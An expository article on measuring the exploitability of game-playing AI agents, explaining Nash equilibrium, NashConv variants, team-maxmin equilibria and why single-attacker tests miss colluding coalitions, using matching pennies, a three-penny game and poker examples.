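# Exploitation of AI agents by colluding coalitions and adversarial teams

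## Games, best responses and what exploitability measures

An AI agent is exploitable if an opponent who knows its strategy can win more than the agent's best possible strategy would allow. Most research on this weakness concerns a single opponent, especially in two-player poker. Agents that bid in auctions, negotiate, or play against several others also risk some of those others coordinating against them. One operator may run all the colluders, or each colluder may expect to profit from cooperating. The tools for measuring both weaknesses come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do.

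### Players, payoffs and strategies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows the main ideas. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails in secret and then reveal their coins together. If the coins match, Even wins Odd's penny. If they differ, Odd wins Even's. The payoffs, with Even's first, are:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
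| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A pure strategy fixes one action for every decision a player might face, which here just means "heads" or "tails". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and a strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. If Even plays heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$, Even's expected payoff works out to

$$u_{\text{Even}}(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1),$$

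and Odd's is the same number with the sign reversed.

So far each player has randomised alone, but players can also randomise together. Suppose Even and Odd watch the same coin toss and both copy the result. Their pennies match every time, although each player's choices alone still look like fair coin flips. If they flipped separate fair coins, they would match only half the time, and no other way of randomising separately would let them match every time without becoming predictable. A strategy that uses a shared random signal is called a correlated strategy. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, represent it as one probability distribution over the combined actions of all the players.

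Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes DeepMind's software library for research on games, distinguishes zero-sum games from identical-interest games, in which all players always receive the same payoff, and from general-sum games, which put no constraint on the total. The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum. With the payoffs that Liu and colleagues use, two cooperators get 0.6 each and two defectors get 0.2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The total varies from 0.4 to 1.2, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

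### Turns and hidden information

Poker and most negotiations unfold in turns, and game theorists draw them as trees. Each node is a history, the sequence of actions so far, and a "chance" player with fixed probabilities deals the cards. Information sets represent what a player cannot see. Each set groups histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must behave the same way at all of them.

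Matching pennies fits this form too. Even puts down a penny first and covers it with a hand. Odd moves second, but the histories "Even chose heads" and "Even chose tails" lie in one information set, so moving second doesn't help. If Even leaves the penny uncovered, the information set splits in two, and Odd sees the coin, plays the opposite, and wins every round. In poker, as *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes it, a player at an information set knows the public betting and their own cards, but cannot distinguish histories that differ only in the opponent's private cards.

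A player in such a game can draw a complete plan at random before play starts (a mixed strategy) or randomise afresh at each information set (a behavioural strategy). Under Kuhn's theorem, the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what they have seen or done. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, stress that the equivalence does not generally hold for players who forget. A team resembles such a player, because one member may not know what another knows.

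### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most when everyone else's strategy stays fixed. If Odd plays heads 70% of the time, Even's best response is to always play heads, for an expected payoff of 0.4. If Odd plays heads half the time, every strategy gives Even an expected payoff of zero, so every strategy is a best response.

Holding the other players' strategies fixed turns the game into a problem for one player. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to train approximate best responses with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. A tester can do the same to a finished agent by freezing it and training an attacker against it. The attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on what a perfect attacker could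 win, because an attacker that fails may just have trained badly.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. No player can gain by a unilateral deviation, which is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may mix. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$. If either $p$ or $q$ moves away from one half, the other player has a strategy that wins more often than it loses.

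A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anybody. In the prisoner's dilemma the only one is mutual defection at 0.2 each.

### The exploitability formula

Most profiles that training produces are not exactly in equilibrium, and exploitability is a measure of how far off they are. For a profile $\sigma$, take each player $i$ in turn, find the best payoff that player could get by deviating alone, and subtract the current payoff:

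$$\delta_i(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

Here $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all players except $i$. The gain $\delta_i$ is never negative, since a player can always keep its current strategy, and all the gains are zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

Researchers disagree, mostly without saying so, about how to combine the gains into one number. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add them up and call the sum NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019) keeps that name for the sum and reserves "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players in two-player constant-sum games. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. *ApproxED* (2023) treats exploitability and NashConv as the same measure. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses the largest single gain, as does Ganzfried's *Projected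 Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). Ganzfried's paper also reports the sum separately, calling it "NashD" or the "sum gap".

In matching pennies with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$, Even earns 0.08 and could earn 0.40 by always playing heads, a gain of 0.32. Odd earns −0.08 and could earn 0.20 by always playing tails, a gain of 0.28.

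| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (NashConv, NashD, sum gap) | $\sum_i \delta_i$ | 0.60 |
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i$ | 0.30 |
| Maximum | $\max_i \delta_i$ | 0.32 |

All three measures are zero for the same strategies, but they otherwise have little in common. A sum also tends to grow with the number of players, so a published figure of, say, 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the measure and its units. The choice of which measure to minimise can also affect the quality of the solution. Ganzfried ran the same descent algorithm twice on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card per player and a single round of betting. Minimising the sum reduced the maximum gain to 0.0016, while minimising the maximum directly reduced it only to 0.0236. The sum is a smoother function than the maximum, and descent methods work better on smooth functions.

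All of these numbers describe a profile, whereas a tester usually has one agent. For two-player zero-sum games there is an older definition, which Ganzfried gives in a footnote, that applies to a single strategy. It needs the value of the game, $v$, which is the expected payoff a player gets when both sides play optimally. The exploitability of player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$ is then

$$v - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

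or how far below the value the worst possible opponent can push it. Matching pennies has value zero, so an Even who plays heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2. An Odd who plays heads 70% of the time has 0.4.

Those two figures add up to 0.60, the same as NashConv. This is no accident. In a zero-sum game the two players' current payoffs cancel when the gains are summed, and so does the value when the two strategies' exploitabilities are summed. Either way what remains is

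$$\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) - \min_{\sigma_2'} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2'),$$

which *ApproxED* identifies as the duality gap, a standard quantity in optimisation. The maxima do not line up in the same way. The larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities is 0.4, but the larger deviation gain is 0.32, because a deviation gain starts from what the player is earning now and not from the value.

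### What an unexploitable strategy guarantees

The value exists because of the minimax theorem. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, trace the case for equilibrium play back to John von Neumann's result of 1928, which in modern notation reads

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = v.$$

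On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy first and the opponent replies with full knowledge of it. In the middle, the order is reversed. Going first is a disadvantage with pure strategies, since whichever of Even and Odd must announce "heads" or "tails" first loses a penny every time. With mixed strategies, the first player commits only to probabilities, not to how the coin will fall, and the disadvantage disappears. If Even announces a probability $p$ of heads, Odd's best reply gives Even an expected payoff of $-|2p-1|$, which has a maximum of zero at $p = 1/2$. The same calculation for Odd also gives zero.

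At a Nash equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 loses only what the opponent gains. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least $v$ in expectation against every opposing strategy, including one designed with full knowledge of player 1's probabilities. By the same reasoning, an agent whose exploitability is 0.05 earns at least $v - 0.05$ in expectation.

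This property made two-player poker a good target for AI. Training programs approach it by keeping regret low, where a player's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra amount that the best single fixed strategy would have earned over those rounds. Carminati and colleagues show that when two players train against each other in a zero-sum game, the NashConv of their average strategies equals their combined regret divided by $T$. Any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds therefore drives exploitability to zero. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies such a rule at every information set. Every competitive Texas hold'em program used it for at least six years before Brown and Sandholm (2019) published Pluribus, their six-player poker agent.

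The guarantee holds on average, not in every round, and the guaranteed value may be bad. In the version of matching pennies where Odd sees Even's coin, the value for Even is −1, so every strategy Even has is unexploitable even though it loses every round. Brown and Sandholm therefore say that an equilibrium strategy does not lose in expectation provided that neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns on each side.

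The guarantee also doesn't ensure much profit against weak opponents. In matching pennies, playing heads and tails with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays heads. In more complicated games, an equilibrium player does profit from an opponent's mistakes, but usually less than a player who tries to exploit them. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker agent, AlphaExploitem, to use the record of earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em, a game with a six-card deck, it won roughly 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against a set of deliberately flawed opponents. A comparison agent trained only against strong versions of itself won about 0.5.

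Exploitability and winnings against a fixed set of opponents can rank agents in opposite orders. In their 2017 experiments on Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared their own training methods with an earlier one, neural fictitious self-play. The earlier method ended up with lower exploitability, but the new methods won more against the fixed opponents.

A player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be exploitable. In matching pennies, an Even player who always plays heads breaks even on average against an Odd player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability, but would lose every round to an Odd player who noticed the pattern and always played tails.

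### One opponent, and then several

The two-step argument needs both of its conditions. Without the zero-sum condition, a strategy taken from a Nash equilibrium can earn less than a cautious strategy would guarantee. Brandl and Brandt give a coordination game in which both players get 2 if both choose action 1, both get 1 if both choose action 2, and both get nothing otherwise. Both choosing action 1 and both choosing action 2 are Nash equilibria with an exploitability of zero. But if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both get nothing, although either could have guaranteed an average of two thirds by choosing action 1 a third of the time. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

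The second condition is that the agent has only one opponent. With three or more players, even in a zero-sum game, what one opponent gives up can go to another opponent instead of to the agent, so the guarantee no longer holds. The formula for $\delta_i$ still works for any number of players, so software can report a small exploitability for a six-player agent, but that number covers only unilateral deviations.

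A coalition is any set of players who can change their strategies together, whether or not they want the same things. Liu and colleagues include a list of permitted coalitions in the description of the game. If the list contains only single players, the game allows only unilateral deviations. Their coalition exploitability is the largest average gain per member that any coalition on the list can get by deviating jointly.

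A team is a coalition whose members share one payoff, so it acts as a single player. Two poker programs that pay their winnings into the same account are a team. Two rival bidders who agree to keep the price down are a coalition but not a team, since each would still prefer to be the one who wins the item cheaply. "Best response" keeps its ordinary meaning for a team because there is only one payoff to maximise. For the bidders, we first have to decide whether a successful deviation must leave both better off or only raise their combined payoff, even if one of them loses.

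Teammates can share a payoff without sharing information. In the setting that Carminati and colleagues study, teammates can agree on a strategy before the game but have no extra communication channel once it starts, and each holds cards the others cannot see. If the team is treated as a single player, that player knows one teammate's cards at one decision and has forgotten them at the next, when a different teammate acts.

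## Why testing one attacker at a time misses joint attacks

### The three-penny game

A third penny is enough to show how much a single-attacker test can miss. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, sets two teammates against one opponent. Each of the three secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then they all reveal their choices. If all three pennies match, the team wins 1 from the opponent. Otherwise nobody wins or loses anything. Think of the opponent as the agent under test and the teammates as its attackers. If the attackers choose heads with independent probabilities $x$ and $y$, and the agent chooses heads with probability $z$, the team's expected winnings are

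$$u(x,y,z) = xyz + (1-x)(1-y)(1-z).$$

When all three toss fair coins, two of the eight equally likely outcomes match, so the team earns 1/4. With $y = z = 1/2$, the formula becomes $x/4 + (1-x)/4$, which is 1/4 for every $x$. An attacker who changes strategy alone therefore gains nothing, and by symmetry the same is true of the other attacker and the agent. The profile is a Nash equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero whether it is measured by the sum, average or maximum of the gains.

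If the two attackers instead copy a single coin toss, their pennies always agree, and the agent's penny matches theirs half the time, so the team earns 1/2. This doubles the agent's expected loss, although its strategy hasn't changed. Against this agent the attackers don't even need the coin, since they also earn 1/2 if both always play heads. But if only one always plays heads while the other keeps tossing, they still earn 1/4.

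The agent can't avoid that loss, because if it plays heads with probability $z$, a pair that knows $z$ wins the larger of $z$ and $1-z$, which is at least 1/2. But an agent that always plays heads has a weakness it could fix. One attacker whose partner still plays at random can win 1/2 from this agent by always playing heads, while the pair can win 1 in every round.

| Team's expected winnings | Agent tosses a fair coin | Agent always plays heads |
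|---|---|---|
| Attackers toss separate coins | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One attacker best-responds, the other tosses | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Attackers copy one shared toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both attackers best-respond together | 1/2 | 1 |

The second row depends on how the partner plays. If the partner always plays tails, a lone attacker can win nothing from an agent that always plays heads. A tester who used that partner would record zero loss for an agent that a pair can beat every time.

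### Four causes of the blind spot

A single-attacker test can miss a joint attack for four different reasons, and each calls for a different change to the test.

Some moves benefit attackers only when several of them act together. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate this with a game they call Offense-Defense. A target can relax or defend, and each of two other players can attack either the target or the other attacker. If the target relaxes while the other two attack each other, their attacks cancel out and everybody gets 0. An attacker who then switches to the target alone wins some amount $\beta$ from it but loses $\beta$ to the other attacker, who is still attacking, and so gains nothing. If both switch to the target, each keeps $\beta$ and the target loses $2\beta$. The attackers have to switch at the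 same time, but they need no secret signal to do so. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. A player who abandons mutual defection alone drops from 0.2 to 0, but Liu and colleagues note that both players gain if both abandon it. A tester has to vary several attackers' strategies at once to find such moves.

Correlated randomness is another advantage, but it matters only when the agent can adapt to the attackers. Against an agent whose strategy is fixed, a team doesn't need to randomise, because its expected winnings from a random plan are an average over definite plans, and at least one of those does as well as the average. Suppose the attackers in the three-penny game toss separately and the agent knows $x$ and $y$. The agent can limit their expected winnings to the smaller of $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$. The product of these two numbers is $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which is at most 1/16, so the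 smaller one is at most 1/4. A shared toss guarantees the team 1/2. The best guarantee with separate randomisation is called the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME), and the best with a shared plan is called TMECor. More generally, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in a paper on computing collusive strategies faster, describe a team's best plan as a draw from a joint distribution over its members' strategies.

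Attackers can also pool private information. Suppose the agent in the three-penny game chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and one attacker sees the agent's penny. That attacker can copy it, but the partner saw nothing and matches only half the time, so the team still earns 1/2 on average. No plan made in advance improves on that. If the attacker can signal the partner, they win 1 every round.

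Card games give colluders the same opportunity. Three-player Kuhn poker has four cards, ranked 1 to 4, with one for each player and one left over. A player holding the 3 normally faces a one-in-three chance that the agent holds the 4. If a partner reveals that they have the 4, the player knows the 3 beats the agent's card. An ordinary best response can't include this trick, because the formula lets a deviating player condition only on what that player can see. Farina points out that a team with a private channel throughout the game effectively becomes a single player.

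Finally, a coalition member can sacrifice their own payoff, which a selfish best response never does. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example with three players: the agent, a giver and a third player. If the giver does nothing, everybody gets 0. The giver can also make a move that takes 1 from the agent and hands it to the third player. The giver gets 0 either way, so a test based on the giver's own gain doesn't detect the harm. If we add a cost of 0.1 to the move, a selfish giver will refuse to make it. A giver who splits the proceeds with the third player will still make it, because together they gain 0.9. Liu and colleagues allow for such arrangements by assuming that coalition members can redistribute their payoffs among themselves. To find these attacks, a tester has to reward the attackers for the group's total payoff, or directly for the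 agent's losses.

### Why an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing

The two-player guarantee relied on the agent losing only what its opponent gains. With a second opponent, one opponent's deviation can hurt the agent without benefiting that opponent, as when the giver passes the agent's money to someone else. The equilibrium condition also doesn't cover two opponents who deviate at once.

Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect the agent even if every opponent also plays one. In one equilibrium of the three-penny game, both attackers always play tails and the agent always plays heads, so nobody wins anything. The agent would lose 1 by switching to tails, and neither attacker can produce a match alone. In the mirror-image equilibrium, the attackers always play heads and the agent always plays tails. If the agent follows the first equilibrium and the attackers follow the second,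 all three pennies come up heads in every round and the agent loses 1, its worst possible result. Each player is following an exact equilibrium strategy, and the attackers need not have colluded. An agent that tossed a fair coin instead would never lose more than 1/2 on average.

Brown and Sandholm make the same point with the Lemonade Stand Game, where each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced. But there are infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements, and if each player independently picks one and takes a spot in it, the resulting positions will probably be uneven.

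Equilibrium strategies can still play well in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) describes an agent that played an exact equilibrium strategy and beat a variety of realistic opponents. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker even though its training method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with that many players. These results are good reasons to expect such agents to do well against similar opponents, but they give no upper bound on what the agents would lose to opponents who had prepared together.

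### What researchers measure in 2026

Research on multiplayer games still mostly reports unilateral measures. Ganzfried calls the largest gain from a single player's deviation the standard metric for closeness to equilibrium. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) aims to compute an exact equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker. An earlier version of the algorithm couldn't solve the full four-card game in 24 hours. The improved version solved it in 1.1 seconds but failed on the five-card game after 8 hours. This is progress on a hard computational problem, but even an exact equilibrium can be vulnerable to joint attacks. The fair-coin profile in the three-penny game is an exact equilibrium, yet the attackers can double their winnings by coordinating.

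Li and Huang also use the largest single-player gain, and they report results for NashConv too. They acknowledge that exploitability has no canonical definition in multiplayer games and say they consider self-interested players without teams. This choice is sensible for their purpose. Strong poker programs compute a complete strategy before play and then refine parts of it during a hand. In two-player zero-sum games, some refinement methods provably never make the program more exploitable, but no such guarantee existed for games with more players. Li and Huang tried a crude method that replaces one player's strategy in part of the game with an exact best response. The largest single-player gain rose by more than 0.02 antes in 80% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and in 12% in three-player Leduc. They then derived a check that catches every such update in their experiments. In six-player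 Kuhn poker, the check takes about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for a more careful refinement.

Unilateral measures can also diagnose faults in a single component. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had language models write programs to play many different games. One component guessed the opponent's hidden cards from their actions. Adding it raised the average unilateral gain in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21, apparently because an opponent who knows how the component works can mislead it. The paper describes low exploitability as worst-case robustness, which is right for two-player zero-sum games, but the same formula would not justify that description with three or more players.

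A team can always let one member deviate while the others carry on as before, so its best attack wins at least as much as the best lone attack by one of its members. If a lone attacker who shares the team's payoff does serious damage, the agent has failed, and testers don't need to train a second attacker to prove it. But the agent may still be vulnerable to a pair of attackers even when the lone attacker finds nothing.

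### When single-attacker tests are enough

There is one useful class of games in which separate tests do add up. Suppose the agent's payoff is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on the agent and one attacker. Game theorists call games with this structure polymatrix games. An example is a tournament in which the agent plays a separate match against each opponent and adds up the scores. Fix the agent's strategy and write $u_j(s_j)$ for what the agent earns against attacker $j$. With $m$ attackers,

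$$\min_{s_1,\ldots,s_m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j(s_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{s_j} u_j(s_j).$$

If the agent's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each attacker, then each attacker can minimise its own term without knowing what the others are doing. MacQueen and Wright use this step to bound an agent's losses to new opponents. Shared randomness doesn't help the attackers either, because the expected payoff depends only on each attacker's own probabilities of choosing each action.

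To use the result, a tester starts from a baseline set of attackers, replaces them one at a time with attackers trained to minimise the agent's payoff, and adds up the losses. The method works in Offense-Defense, which is a polymatrix game. Each attacker can take $\beta$ from the relaxing target, which adds up to the joint loss of $2\beta$. But each attacker must be trained to minimise the target's payoff. An attacker that maximises its own payoff gains nothing by attacking the target, so a test with selfish attackers can give a total loss of zero in the same game.

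Testers can also easily be wrong about whether the payoff splits into pairwise terms. In the three-penny game, it doesn't. Suppose an agent always plays heads and two attackers always play tails. If either attacker switches to heads, the agent loses nothing, but if both switch, it loses 1. A tester can run the same comparison on any agent by replacing two attackers separately and then together. If the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses, the payoff doesn't split into pairwise terms. A match is some evidence that it does, but proves little about other strategies.

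Poker pots can also fail the condition. In Bad Card, a small game from MacQueen and Wright, a player who calls with a bad card loses if either of two opponents with good cards also calls. A second opponent's call adds nothing to the loss, so MacQueen and Wright show that no set of pairwise payoffs reproduces the game. Folding a good card is a mistake for a selfish player, and once they remove that option, the game does split into pairwise payoffs.

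That last observation may help explain why programs trained against copies of themselves do well in multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright trained such strategies for three-player Leduc and looked for a pairwise game that matched the payoffs among them. On average, the payoffs differed by at most 0.009, and no player could gain more than 0.004 by deviating within a pairing. From these figures, their theorem gives a limit of about 0.026 on what an agent would lose against strategies from other training runs. The calculated limits averaged 2.5 times the worst actual loss in each set of runs. But the approximation covers only the kinds of strategies that self-play produces. Colluders who trained together to attack the agent might play quite differently, and then the limit wouldn't apply.

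Even when a game splits into pairs, testing attackers one at a time may not be enough if they can communicate during play. Suppose an agent negotiates separately with two buyers and has the same secret minimum price for both. Its total profit is the sum of its profits from the two negotiations, and separate tests are enough as long as the buyers don't communicate. If the first buyer discovers the minimum price and tells the second, the second buyer's offer depends on what happened in the first negotiation, and separate tests will understate the agent's loss.

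## Specifying who colludes and what they can communicate

How much the two buyers can take from the agent depends on whether they can talk between negotiations. A tester has to settle questions like this before training any attackers, because readers can learn little from a reported loss to "a coalition" without knowing how many opponents colluded, how they divided the proceeds and what they could tell each other.

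### Who is in the coalition

The simplest choice is to fix the members in advance, for example by having players 2 and 3 collude against player 1. If the tester doesn't know who will collude, Liu and colleagues' list of permitted coalitions can include every group up to some maximum size. At a six-player poker table, the agent's five opponents can form 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and one group of five. Coalitions of the same size may differ in strength. In *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018) computed strategies for colluding pairs in a three-player version of Leduc poker with four card ranks. The pair won about 0.20 per hand when their opponent acted first, but lost about 0.02 when the opponent acted last.

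If the attackers' only aim is to hurt the agent, adding a member never weakens the coalition, so a tester who only wants the worst case can test only the largest permitted coalitions. Smaller coalitions are still worth testing to find out how many colluders an attack needs.

The tester also has to decide whether members can pay each other. Farina and colleagues describe poker players who share their winnings after the game. Such a coalition is a team that tries to maximize its total winnings, even when the joint plan requires one member to lose a hand. If the coalition includes all of the agent's opponents in a zero-sum game, its total winnings equal the agent's loss. If another player is outside the coalition, the two amounts can differ, because the colluders may profit more by attacking that player and leaving the agent alone. The tester can then reward attackers for their profits to measure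 what a profit-seeking coalition would do to the agent, or for the agent's losses to measure what a hostile one could do. Without side payments, the tester has to track each member's gain separately.

One person who operates several accounts doesn't need side payments or trust to coordinate them. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) calls this a coordinated adversary, a single player who sees everything each account sees and chooses all of their actions. The limit on coalition size then depends on how many accounts the attacker can afford, which may exceed the number of real participants. False-name bids in auctions work this way. But if the accounts are separate copies of a program with no channel between them, they can follow a shared plan but can't tell each other what they see, so the single-player model overstates their power.

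### Three levels of communication

Two attackers, 1 and 2, face an agent $A$, and $u$ is the attackers' expected payoff as a team. In each model below, the agent knows how the attackers choose their actions and replies as well as it can, but doesn't see the results of their random draws.

In the weakest model, the attackers can't coordinate their randomness. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the corresponding solution, the TME:

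$$\max_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\ \min_{\sigma_A}\ u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_A).$$

Researchers often call this the no-communication case, which is slightly misleading. The strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the best possible pair, so the attackers behave as if they had planned together, but they cannot synchronise their random choices. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) summarises von Stengel and Koller's main results: every TME of a game has the same value, and no Nash equilibrium gives the team more.

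In the second model, the attackers agree on a shared random plan before play and then can't talk. If $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are their sets of pure strategies, the team chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over pairs of them:

$$\max_{\mu\in\Delta(\Pi_1\times\Pi_2)}\ \min_{\sigma_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\pi_1,\pi_2)\sim\mu}\big[u(\pi_1,\pi_2,\sigma_A)\big].$$

This is TMECor, which Farina describes as a procedure with sealed envelopes. The attackers meet in secret and write several plans, each fixing what both of them will do in every situation. They put each plan in its own envelope. Just before the game, they draw one envelope with the agreed probabilities and follow the plan inside. If both can see the same clock, they can make the draw without meeting, by feeding the time into the same random number generator to select the same envelope. Copies of one program could do this without exchanging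 any messages.

In the strongest model, the attackers exchange private messages throughout the game and become one player. If $\sigma_T$ is a strategy for a player who sees everything that either attacker sees, the problem is the ordinary two-player one:

$$\max_{\sigma_T}\ \min_{\sigma_A}\ u(\sigma_T,\sigma_A).$$

Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, describe the same arrangement with a mediator. The attackers report what they observe, and the mediator tells each of them what to do next. Celli and Gatti point out that each increase in communication keeps the team's earlier options and adds new ones, so it can never lower the value of the game to the team.

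### What a shared coin adds

Farina and colleagues give an example in which attackers who randomise separately can't reproduce a coordinated result. The opponent secretly goes left or right. Attacker 1 then chooses A or B and attacker 2 chooses C or D, and neither sees any earlier move. The team gets 2 if the opponent went left and the attackers chose A and C, or if the opponent went right and they chose B and D. Otherwise it gets nothing. The attackers toss a fair coin beforehand and play A and C on heads, B and D on tails. Whatever the opponent does, their choices match its move half the time, so they earn 1 on average.

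Now suppose they randomise separately, with attacker 1 choosing A with probability $p$ and attacker 2 choosing C with probability $q$. To copy the coordinated play, they would need

$$pq=\tfrac12,\qquad p(1-q)=0,\qquad (1-p)q=0.$$

The first equation rules out $p=0$ and $q=0$. The other two then force $q=1$ and $p=1$, which makes $pq$ equal to 1 instead of 1/2. Without the coin, the attackers can guarantee at most 1/2, because the game is the three-penny game with a doubled prize.

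The same gap breaks the minimax theorem. In the original three-penny game, with $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the three players' probabilities of heads, attackers who commit first can guarantee only 1/4. If the agent commits first, it can't hold them below 1/2:

$$\max_{x,y}\min_z u = \tfrac14 \;<\; \tfrac12 = \min_z\max_{x,y} u.$$

The theorem applies only if each side can mix any two of its strategies. Attackers who randomise separately can both play heads or both play tails, but they cannot play a half-and-half mix of those two strategies. A shared plan makes such mixes possible, so the problem becomes convex and both sides of the formula equal 1/2.

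| | Separate randomising (TME) | Plan agreed before play (TMECor) | Private messages during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's guaranteed payoff | Lowest | At least as high | Highest |
| Value in the three-penny game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Convex problem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax theorem holds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty in games with turns | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate | NP-hard | Polynomial time |

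"NP-hard" means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. If the agent's side is also a team, the first two problems probably get harder. In their 2026 paper on team games, Carminati and colleagues prove that these problems are then complete for $\Sigma_2^P$ and $\Delta_2^P$ respectively, two complexity classes that contain all of NP.

The strongest attackers, those who communicate fully, are thus the easiest to compute. The amount they can win is an upper limit on what the same attackers could win with less communication. If that limit is acceptably low, a tester can skip the harder calculations.

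Attackers don't need a shared coin against a frozen agent, so the first two models give the same answer in that kind of test. The difference between them still matters when a tester wants to know how much of a loss was unavoidable. For an agent that must commit to a strategy, the right-hand side of the formula gives the unavoidable loss. This is the TMECor value, 1/2 in the three-penny game, even if the attackers randomise separately. A tester who used the TME value of 1/4 as the benchmark would blame the agent for losses that no fixed strategy could prevent.

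### Signals through public moves

Colluders who can't talk during play can still communicate. Farina and colleagues note that colluders can agree to use certain actions as signals, for example to show that they hold particular cards. The other players see these actions but don't know what they signal.

Carminati and colleagues' 2026 paper isolates this trick in a small game. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to one attacker, who then announces a bit that everyone hears. The partner and the agent each guess the original bit. The team wins 1 if the partner is right and the agent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise. An honest announcement is useless because the agent hears it too. If the attackers randomise separately, they can win at most a quarter of the time, for an average of −1/2. If they instead toss a coin in secret before the game and agree that heads means "tell the truth" and tails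 means "say the opposite", the partner can decode the announcement perfectly, while the agent learns nothing from it. The team then wins half the time and averages 0. A private channel would add nothing, since the agent would still guess correctly half the time.

Even a fixed code may be enough against a frozen agent. If the agent always believes the announcement, the first attacker can always lie, the partner can always reverse the lie, and the team wins every round.

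Signalling fails when the partner can't see the signal. In another of Farina and colleagues' examples, the opponent moves left or right, and one attacker sees the move and responds. The second attacker sees neither the opponent's move nor the response. The second attacker can learn from the envelope how the first would respond to each move, but can learn which move the opponent made only from a message during play.

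With ordinary limits on computing power, software attackers can use public-key encryption to turn a public chat channel into a private one. The agent may notice that they are exchanging encrypted messages, but it can't read them. *Hidden-Role Games* treats public and private messages as separate cases, but only because its players have unlimited computing power. Unless the rules block encrypted messages, a tester should treat software attackers with a public channel as one player.

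### How much coordination is worth

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) bounds how much a team can lose when its members randomise separately, in games where all players move once, at the same time. If there are $n$ players with $m$ actions each, $n-1$ of them form the team, and the team's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the TMECor value is at most $m^{n-2}$ times the TME value.

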